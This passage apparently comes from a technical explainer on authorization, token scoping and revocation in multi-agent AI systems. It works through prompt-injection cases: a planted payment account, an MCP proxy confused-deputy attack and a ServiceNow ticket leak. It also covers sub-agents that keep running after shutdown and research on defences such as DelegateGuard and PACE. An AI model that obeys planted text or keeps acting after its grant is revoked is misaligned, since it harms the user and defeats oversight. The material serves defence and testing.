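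**The state of the grant.** Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after its task has finished, and that a call that was appropriate as the first step may not be appropriate as the fiftieth. The service or gateway therefore needs to check whether the task is still open, how many calls the task has made, and whether anyone has revoked the grant.

### The planted payment

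The result of these checks depends on which token reaches the payments service. Suppose the planted text asks for a payment to the attacker's account. The invoice agent might hold Ana's original token or the narrowed token it obtained for the invoice store. In a third case, Ana did ask for the invoice to be paid, and the planted text changes only the account number that reaches the payments agent.

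| Check | Ana's original token | Narrowed token for the invoice store | Payments agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | Pass | **Refused** | Pass |
| Sender's key | No key to check | Not reached | Pass |
| Subject and actor | Pass, because Ana may pay | Not reached | Pass |
| Scope | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| Arguments | **Refused** if compared with the supplier register | Not reached | **Refused** if compared with the supplier register |
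| State of the grant | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

In the second case, narrowing authority stops the payment early. In the third case, the payments agent needs its authority, so stopping the payment depends on checking the arguments. A service that checks only the token would pay the attacker.

### The Model Context Protocol's token rules

The Model Context Protocol applies several of these checks to the hop between an agent and a tool server. Authorization is optional under the July 28, 2026 revision of the protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers reached over the web should follow its rules if they support authorization, while programs on the same machine should instead take their credentials from their environment.

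Under these rules, the client (the program that connects the agent to the server) must identify the intended server when it requests a token and send the token with every web request. The server must verify that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. If the server needs to call another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

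Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* explains why the protocol bans tool servers from passing tokens on to other services. The next service might treat the token as already checked by the tool server, or treat the request as the tool server's own. Agents could also bypass limits on the number of requests, and the logs might attribute a request to the wrong program.

A server must answer an invalid or expired token with error 401. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should answer with error 403 and list the scopes the call needs. A client acting for a user should then ask for a new token that adds those scopes to the ones it requested before. This is convenient for ordinary work, but a refused payment can lead the client to request the "pay" scope. The authorization server should treat that request as a new decision and refuse any scope outside the task's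 root grant, unless someone authorized to do so approves the exact payment.

The current revision has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of a half-finished job gives the client an identifier, called a handle, which the client sends back later as an ordinary argument. Servers must not accept the handle as proof of identity, because anyone who guessed it could then continue Ana's job. Knowing a handle, like knowing a file name in Hardy's example, should not give access to what it names. Servers should therefore store each handle together with the user's identity from the verified token.

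Many servers do not meet these rules. Zhou and colleagues found servers with no authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and Dantuluri and Sundi report that every one had at least one authentication flaw.

### The proxy attack

In the protocol's documentation, "confused deputy" refers to a particular attack on proxy servers, which give agents access to an outside service. Suppose Ana's company runs a proxy for a document service. The proxy always uses the same client identifier with that service, "mcp-proxy", whichever program is connecting through it.

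1. Ana connects her assistant through the proxy and approves access on the document service's consent screen.
2. The document service's authorization server stores a cookie in her browser, recording that she has approved "mcp-proxy".
3. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login results.
4. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts a login for the new client, and she clicks it.
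5. The document service's authorization server receives a request from "mcp-proxy", finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy receives the approval, creates a login code and sends it to the new client's registered address, which belongs to the attacker.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the document service through the proxy as Ana.

The attack needs the fixed identifier, open registration of new clients, the remembered consent, and a proxy that does not ask for consent itself. Ana approved the proxy when she connected her assistant, and the proxy then used that approval for a program she had never seen. Checking the token afterwards would not help much, because the token is genuine and has the proxy as its audience and Ana as its subject.

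The proxy must therefore ask for consent separately for each client. It has to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user's browser to the outside service. If the client is not on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the registered one.

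The proxy must also create a random, single-use value for each login and check it when the browser returns. It must not store this value in the browser until the user approves. If it stores the value earlier, an attacker could use a crafted link to skip the consent page. The July revision deprecates the automatic registration that makes step 3 easy, but proxies that still support it remain vulnerable.

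### Cancelling a task that is already running

If Ana cancels her request while the agents are working, the system should revoke her root grant and every grant that came from it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard's check for revoked grants with five workers that tried to finish an otherwise legitimate transmission after their task had been cancelled. DelegateGuard refused all five transmissions, whereas a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them.

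Shared agents make this harder. If the invoice agent is also working for Ben, shutting it down would interrupt his task. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single delegation link and keeping any agent that still has another valid path to a root grant. Simultaneous revocations have to be evaluated together, because an agent with one path from Ana and one from Ben can continue if it loses either but should stop if it loses both.

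Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, add that a shared agent must explicitly switch to its remaining authority before it continues. Otherwise Ana's cancelled work could carry on under Ben's grant. They also explain why the usual signs that a task has stopped are unreliable:

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service accepts the cancellation | The service has tried or agreed to cancel | Sub-agents and prepared actions may continue |
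| The agent's process ends | One program has stopped | Remote tasks and queued messages may continue |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, and jobs already accepted, may still work |

Cancellation in both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent is a request and doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped. Suppose the payments agent puts a payment in a queue just before Ana cancels. The company then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but the queue still contains the payment. The payments service therefore has to check the grant again just before it moves the money.

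Zhu and Wang call this barrier a fence. In their simulated tests, a late action got through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that revoked the root grant without fences. It was refused in two runs that used both root revocation and fences, in one run after a restart, and in another with an outdated process. If a service cannot confirm that it has stopped, their system reports the result as indeterminate, which is more useful to an administrator than a false report that the service has stopped.

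### How much a short lifetime helps

A service that validates tokens offline may not find out about a revocation at all. Short lifetimes limit the damage, particularly because revoking one token may not revoke those exchanged for it. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the worst case, in which someone revokes a token just after it was issued:

unauthorized calls = calls per second × token lifetime in seconds

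| Agent's speed | One-hour token | One-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| One call every 10 seconds | 360 calls | 6 calls |
| One call per second | 3,600 calls | 60 calls |
| 100 calls per second | 360,000 calls | 6,000 calls |

If revocation is equally likely at any point in a token's life, a revoked token stays usable for an average of 30 minutes with a one-hour lifetime and 30 seconds with a one-minute lifetime. The shorter lifetime reduces exposure by a factor of 60, but an agent that works for eight hours needs 480 tokens instead of 8. The authorization server must also refuse to renew a token once the task has been cancelled, because otherwise the agent can keep extending its access.

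A token can instead be valid for a fixed number of calls. A limit of 50 allows at most 50 unauthorized calls, however fast the agent works. Parakhin simulated an agent making 100 calls per unit of time with a token that lasted 60 units. Expiry alone allowed 6,000 unauthorized calls, sending the revocation to every agent allowed 500 because the message took five units to arrive, and a 50-call limit allowed 50. These results follow directly from the assumptions, so they illustrate the formula but are not measurements of real systems. In a chain, each agent's token has its own limit, so three agents with 50 calls each could make 150 unauthorized calls.

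The payments service should look up the state of the grant before every payment, because even one unauthorized call is too many. The invoice store can probably rely on one-minute tokens for reads. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay of a live lookup acceptable in most cases, because agents nearly always have network access. It also describes tokens that last about five minutes and that agents must keep renewing. Being able to revoke any branch of a chain adds a delay that grows with the chain's depth.

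### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them stops. Reid and colleagues describe this happening unseen when someone terminates the supervisor. They recommend that the supervisor pass the shutdown on to every agent it started, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the message never arrives. The platform should also cap the number of sub-agents, their calls and the resources they use.

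A supervisor that has crashed cannot pass on a revocation, so its sub-agents' credentials should expire without any action from it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design, called heartbeat-bound credentials, in which a sub-agent's authority lapses unless its parent regularly proves that it is still running. If services tolerate 30 seconds without a proof, an orphaned sub-agent can keep using its authority for about that long. However, a network fault can also stop healthy agents. That risk is reasonable for agents that make payments, but perhaps not for an agent that only reads data to write a long report.

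### What a log entry needs

An investigator should be able to work out who asked for an action, how the request reached the service and why the service allowed or refused it. For the planted payment with the narrowed token, a complete record could contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and time | Task 8841, 09:21:30 |
| User | Ana |
| Current actor | Invoice agent, copy 3 |
| Earlier actors | Assistant, copy 1 |
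| Person responsible for the agent | Head of accounts systems |
| Token identifiers | This token and the one exchanged for it |
| Action and arguments | Pay 4,800 euros to an account ending in 3391 |
| Material the agent had read | Supplier 417's invoice 2207 |
| Decision and reason | Refused: wrong audience |
| Policy and approvals | Policy version 14, no approval |

The payments service cannot fill in every row. For example, it has no record of which invoice the agent read, so the software that runs the agent has to supply that. All the logs therefore need the same task identifier, and the tokens should carry it from hop to hop. Reid and colleagues would also link each agent to a named person who oversees it.

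The log should contain token identifiers but never usable tokens, since attackers can steal tokens from server logs, according to the protocol's security rules. It should record successful actions as well as refusals, and be tamper-evident so that an intruder cannot remove entries unnoticed. Complete records can be useful for audits. The *CapLite* audit rederived the policy from the logged requests and the list of tools, then checked every executed call without relying on the agent's own account.

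## Testing the limits, and what still gets through

A company that has set up grants, tokens and checks still has to test whether they block what they should. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong with authority along a chain. In each of the first four, the tester breaks only one rule, so a refusal shows which check works.

| Test | What to do in Ana's system | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
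| Ask for a wider scope | Give the invoice agent a token with only "read", and have it request "read write" at the invoice store | An error, or a token with only "read" |
| Replay a token elsewhere | Send the invoice store's "read" token to the mail service, then to the invoice store from an agent without the right key | Refused both times; a bearer token passes the second time |
| Mix tokens from two tasks | Exchange the token addressed to the invoice agent, using the payments agent's credential as the actor token | Refused |
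| Act after revocation | Revoke Ana's root grant while a payment is in the queue | No payment and no new tokens; reads stop once the remaining tokens expire |
| Misuse a proper permission | Plant text that leads the invoice agent to mark a genuine invoice as a duplicate | The authorization checks allow it, so something else has to catch it |

Each attack needs a legitimate request alongside it that should succeed, because a service that refuses everything would pass the first four tests. A script can replace the model in those four tests, since the checks should hold whatever the model does.

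To test whether the server will issue a token with a wider scope, the tester should decode the new token as well as read the server's response, because the receiving service acts on the token. An "invalid_target" error means the server rejected the requested service, so the result doesn't show whether it would also have rejected the wider scope.

**Replay.** A service may lose its record of accepted signed proofs when it restarts, so the tester should repeat the replay test after a restart. The tester should also send the same proof to two running copies of the service at once.

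**Mixed tokens.** The payments agent should be allowed to act for Ana. Otherwise the server may refuse it for that reason alone, and the tester won't learn whether the server can detect a splice. If the server enforces "may_act", that claim should also permit the agent, so that the refusal comes from the mismatch between the token's audience and the actor. Jones and colleagues specify the error code "invalid_request" for tokens that break a server's policy.

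**Revocation.** Reid and colleagues note that a revocation during a long task must interrupt agents that are already working, so a check at the start is not enough. After the revocation, the tester should also try the tokens that agents obtained in exchange for Ana's.

### A prototype that failed to compare scopes

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) ran 15 attacks on a prototype in which agents for a patient, a hospital and an insurer handle a reimbursement claim. At each hop, the prototype checks a signature from the agent making the request and, separately, a record of the authority passed down the chain. It rejected 14 of the attacks, including altered amounts, replayed requests and an unauthorized extra agent.

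The attack that got past the software changed the scope that the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve reimbursements. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but never compared one scope with the next. Donno and colleagues ran this attack on the path check alone. In the full system, an outsider would also have needed the key that protects the record.

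A further experiment gave the hospital's agent that key, which is shared by all the components that create or check the record. The agent raised the maximum claim from 120 to 9,000 euros, recalculated the protective code and signed its request as usual. The insurer's agent accepted the request, because the code proved only that someone with the key had written the record. A tester should therefore give the attacking agent every key it holds in normal operation.

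### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi's authorization broker avoids the shared key. It signs tokens with a secret that no agent holds, issues a narrower token at every handover, and checks every tool call. They built it in about 160 lines of Python and compared it with their model of common practice, in which every agent gets the same broad bearer token.

Their main experiment measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do. They created an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a tool paired with a resource, and generated 2,000 random delegations. With the bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every delegation. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions in its assigned subtask, an average of 1.5.

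This result follows from the design, because the broker allows only the delegated actions. The average of 1.5 is therefore the average size of the subtasks that the experiment generated. Doubling the environment to 16,200 actions would make the reduction look twice as large without any change to the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on these sizes. They put more weight on the sub-agent's reach staying the same as the environment grows. This is a real advantage of narrow grants, though it is clear from the rule without running 2,000 scenarios.

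The other results differ in how much they add:

| Result | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| The broker blocked all four of the paper's threats | The code applies its rules in the chosen scenarios |
| It resisted 11 attacks on its own design | The code has no gap in several places where programmers often leave one |
| It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens | Malformed tokens do not slip through; guessing a valid signature was never realistic |
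| It accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity | Tying a token to its holder is only as strong as the system that proves the holder's identity |

The 11 attacks are the most useful part for someone building a similar system. They include removing a restriction, asking for a wider scope during an exchange, delegating a token that belongs to another agent, and using a token whose parent has been revoked. A programmer could easily make a mistake in defending against any of these, so the tests could have failed. The stolen identity attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected.

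The experiments did not use a language model, so they cannot show how often agents would need the broker or how often narrow grants would block real work.

### DelegateGuard's experiments

Tran-Truong and colleagues did include models in their tests of DelegateGuard, the enforcement point that keeps a record of every grant. They used five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. Each had one legitimate destination for its data. The attacks planted text in a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The text was meant to make agents send data outside, widen a grant or act after revocation. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate version of the task.

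When a script proposed the actions, DelegateGuard refused all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this only as a check that the code matches its specification, since every attack attempted something outside the grant. They view a run over 517,401 real Enron emails in much the same way, because DelegateGuard decides from labels and destinations and never reads the text.

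The tests with models are more informative. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 attacks, respectively. Unlike the blocking, which again follows from the design, these counts depend on how the models behaved, and they show that the models offered almost no protection of their own.

The next test used 90 longer runs with Qwen2.5-7B, half of them attacked, in which agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%) without DelegateGuard and in 9 (20%) with it. All the legitimate tasks still finished with DelegateGuard in place.

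All nine remaining leaks came from code review. In that workflow, an agent reads about a security flaw that is still secret and then posts a comment in a code repository, as it is supposed to, where outsiders can read it. The 45 attacked runs covered each of the five workflows nine times, so the leak rate of 0.20 reflects code review leaking every time and the other four workflows never leaking. When Tran-Truong and colleagues replayed their attacks on three more workflows with visible destinations, 36 of 84 succeeded. None succeeded when they treated every destination as internal.

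They also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defenses. The first two columns below come from 450 scripted runs of whole workflows, and the last two from separate tests with five attempts each.

| Defense | Share of attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed | Actions allowed after revocation | Wrong data allowed to a permitted destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
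| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Labels that restrict where data may go | 20% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scan of outgoing content for the secret | 0% | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A fixed list of destinations limited leakage as well as DelegateGuard did. A company worried only about data going to unfamiliar addresses could start with such a list. Grants are worth the extra work when tasks get cancelled, when agents delegate to one another, or when one destination should receive some kinds of data but not others.

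### Why a permitted and visible destination leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the code-review leaks result from what the monitor checks, not from a bug in their software. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that decides based on a grant's holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history, but ignores what a message contains and how much. If such a monitor permits a destination that outsiders can see, an agent can leak a secret through that destination.

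Suppose the payments agent is allowed to send the supplier a short message with each payment. The agent has also seen the supplier's record, which includes an internal note that the company will drop the supplier in January.

1. The agent proposes the message "Invoice 2207". The holder, purpose, operation, destination and labels all fit the grant, so the monitor allows it.
2. A hijacked agent proposes "They will drop you in January" and leaves everything else the same.
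3. The monitor does not consider the text, so its inputs are identical and it must give the same answer.
4. The supplier reads the note.

The proof shows that a better policy of the same kind would not help, because any such policy that refuses the second message must also refuse the first.

Under the proposition, "arbitrary" secrets can leak, but this holds only if the labels do not reveal the secret. If trusted software labeled the internal note separately and the label stayed with the text, the monitor could refuse the second message. It still could not distinguish two messages with the same label. In code review, the agent needs the secret flaw to do its job, so the grant has to include the flaw's label.

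A designer can also limit how much information the agent's output can carry. If the agent can only pick one of eight open invoice numbers from a list, its choice can reveal at most three bits per payment, since 2³ = 8. That is far too little to leak a sentence, but an attacker could combine the bits from many payments.

### Which attacks capabilities prevent

Proposition 1 is about secrets getting out. Rajani and colleagues had proved a related result about bad data getting in ten years earlier. They wrote what they believed was the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks. Take a program that runs alongside an attacker's code, and a set of protected locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is safe if at least one of these conditions holds for every location:

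- The attacker's code makes no difference to the location's final value.
- The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

If neither holds, the attacker has used the program to do something that the attacker could not do alone. Four of their examples show where capabilities help:

| What the attacker controls | Example | Do capabilities prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to | Hardy's user names the billing file | Yes |
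| The value that the deputy writes | A web server copies a visitor's text into a protected database | No |
| A condition that the deputy tests | The deputy writes 41 or 42 depending on the attacker's input | No |
| A value that the deputy writes through a stored reference | The deputy finds a reference to a protected location in memory and uses it | No |

In every example except Hardy's, the deputy already has the capability, and the attacker only influences how the deputy uses it. The planted account number in Ana's chain is an attack of this kind.

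Capabilities prevent every attack in the model if the deputy never gets a reference to a protected location, either in its code or from memory. Rajani and colleagues concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. For example, a payments agent that can never access a bank account is safe from these attacks but can't make payments.

Their alternative is to label each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, including through conditions like the choice between 41 and 42. The system refuses to write a value to a location that requires a more trusted source. They prove that this stops every confused deputy attack in their model, but it also stops harmless programs, such as one that copies data from a less trusted location with no attacker present.

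Some untrusted influence is also necessary. Hardy's compiler should charge more for a longer program, so the user's file has to affect the bill. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer mark such code as deliberately acting on someone else's input, and their guarantee doesn't cover the marked code. Paying invoices needs the same exception, because the amount comes from the supplier. Somebody has to decide which parts of an invoice may determine a payment, since that can't be settled by a proof.

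### What the broker paper means by blocking

In the broker paper, Dantuluri and Sundi claim to block the confused deputy, but their security goal is narrower than the threat they define. They define the threat as injected content that leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. Their security goal requires only that a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it, which does not rule out attacks that stay within that authority.

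The broker meets that goal. But the paper's definition of the threat also includes changing the account number in a permitted payment, and the broker allows this unless the grant specifies the permitted account.

The three papers therefore agree if "blocks the confused deputy" means "stops a confused deputy from exceeding its grant". A narrower grant stops more attacks, because more of them would have to exceed it to succeed. An attacker can change almost nothing if the grant is to pay 4,800 euros to one named account, but can change the account, the amount and the timing if the grant is to pay suppliers.

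### The ServiceNow attack under narrow grants

The ServiceNow attack shows how much depends on that detail. An administrator asked an agent to categorize a ticket, INC0000002, and text planted in that ticket led a second agent to copy a confidential ticket, INC0000001, into INC0000002. One column of the table assumes the administrator's request had produced a grant to read INC0000002 and set its category, with no further handovers. The other assumes a grant to read and update tickets in general, with handovers allowed.

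| Step | Grant for one ticket | Grant for all tickets |
|---|---|---|
| A low-privileged user files INC0000002 with planted text | Allowed | Allowed |
| The categorizing agent reads it | Allowed | Allowed |
| The categorizing agent recruits the record-management agent | **Refused** | Allowed |
| The record-management agent reads INC0000001 | **Refused** | Allowed |
| It copies the contents into the description of INC0000002 | **Refused** | Allowed |
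| The user opens their own ticket | Allowed | Allowed |

The grant for one ticket stops the attack in three separate ways. Even if the company allowed handovers, the second agent could not receive more than the first agent's grant, which does not include INC0000001. The general grant does not stop this attack, although it is much narrower than an administrator's full privileges. It would stop the other attacks that AppOmni reported (creating an administrator and emailing out records) because neither is an operation on a ticket.

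Even with the narrowest grant, planted text could lead the agent to file the ticket under a category that gets faster attention. The grant allows this because the agent has to read the user's description and set a category. This is similar to the example in which an attacker's input decides between 41 and 42.

A different task would bring back the original leak. If the administrator asks an agent to find similar incidents and summarize them in INC0000002, the agent needs to read other tickets and write to a ticket that the low-privileged user can open. The destination is both permitted and visible to the attacker, as in Proposition 1. The company could remove the visible destination by having the agent write its summary in a field that only staff can see, which is safer than trying to recognize every bad summary.

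### Tracking where data came from

To catch misuse inside a grant, the receiving service needs information that the grant does not contain, such as the origin of each value. If the payments service receives a record showing that an account number came from an invoice and not from the supplier register, it can refuse the payment or ask a person.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design that uses two models to make the origins of data easier to control. One plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads that text and can only return values. A planted instruction therefore cannot add a payment to the plan, but the second model can still return the attacker's account number, so systems such as CaMeL and FIDES also label data by its source. According to the paper, such guarantees hold only where data is tracked, and tracking rarely covers the whole system.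 For example, one agent might save a value in a spreadsheet that keeps no labels, and another might then read it as ordinary data.

Labels also spread, because once an agent has read something sensitive, a cautious system treats everything the agent does afterwards as sensitive. The rules then restrict more and more useful work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using random tasks of 20 tool calls and no language model. They calculated the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some. This is a rough measure of lost usefulness, since a real system would not block all those calls.

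With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a star layout, in which all messages pass through one central agent, raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. The central agent collects every label that passes through it, and Ana's assistant could easily end up in that position. Connecting all the agents directly avoids this, but five agents then need 10 links and 20 agents need 190, and someone has to monitor them all. Keeping the sensitive tools with a few agents also helped.

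No layout prevented the spread completely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a trusted step that removes a label when the data is safe to release. In Ana's case, ordinary code could add up the invoices and release the total without the label that covers each invoice. Somebody has to write and check each of these steps, because a careless one lets data leak again.

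*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines origin tracking with a check on what each call would do, such as which file it would change or who would receive a message. The check compares these effects with what the user's own request authorizes. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most three points.

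Li and colleagues removed parts of PACE in turn and compared the results over 1,167 paired cases. Most of the security gain came from the check on effects, which is a good reason to build precise grants and argument checks before full tracking of origins. PACE's tracking also misses secrets that a model has paraphrased, translated or split up. The tested version can restore some calls that the tracking had blocked, so its strictest guarantees do not cover all of its behavior.

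In a smaller test, attackers who adapted to PACE failed in all 30 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, their true success rate could still be almost 10%. All 30 attempts aimed at actions outside the granted authority, where this kind of defense should be strongest, so the test did not measure how PACE handles a wrong value inside the grant.

### Checking content

In Tran-Truong and colleagues' comparison, the scan prevented all leaks by blocking every message that contained the secret. It also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because they had to send that same content to the user or to an internal record. A contract summary, for example, has to include details from the contract.

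The remaining task, code review, was the only one with a destination that outsiders could read. Scanning only such destinations would therefore probably have stopped the leaks in that test without blocking any legitimate work. The scan would work less well outside the test, because it searched for a known marker placed in the secret, and a hijacked model can describe a real secret in other words.

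A model that judges the meaning of a message might catch some of those cases, but planted text may fool it too. It is also far slower than an authorization check, a delay that is acceptable for a public comment but wasteful for every internal read. For short messages such as payment references, a fixed format takes less computation and is more reliable than either check.

### Asking a person

AppOmni advises requiring human approval. In the ServiceNow attack, this could have let the administrator notice that a request to categorize one ticket had turned into an update containing another ticket's text. The tester should confirm that the approval step is on, because an administrator can turn on a ServiceNow setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does.

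If Ana's company makes 200 payments a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, somebody spends 100 minutes a day reviewing payments. The reviewer also needs the right information, because "Pay 4,800 euros to supplier 417" looks correct even when the account number belongs to the attacker.

A better design lets software approve payments that match the supplier register and an open invoice, and sends a person only the exceptions, such as a new account number. The person can then call the supplier on a phone number the company already has, since the one on the invoice may also be the attacker's.

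A reviewer helps less when the agent reports a false total, because checking it means adding up the invoices again. The invoice store can add them up instead and compare the result with the agent's answer.
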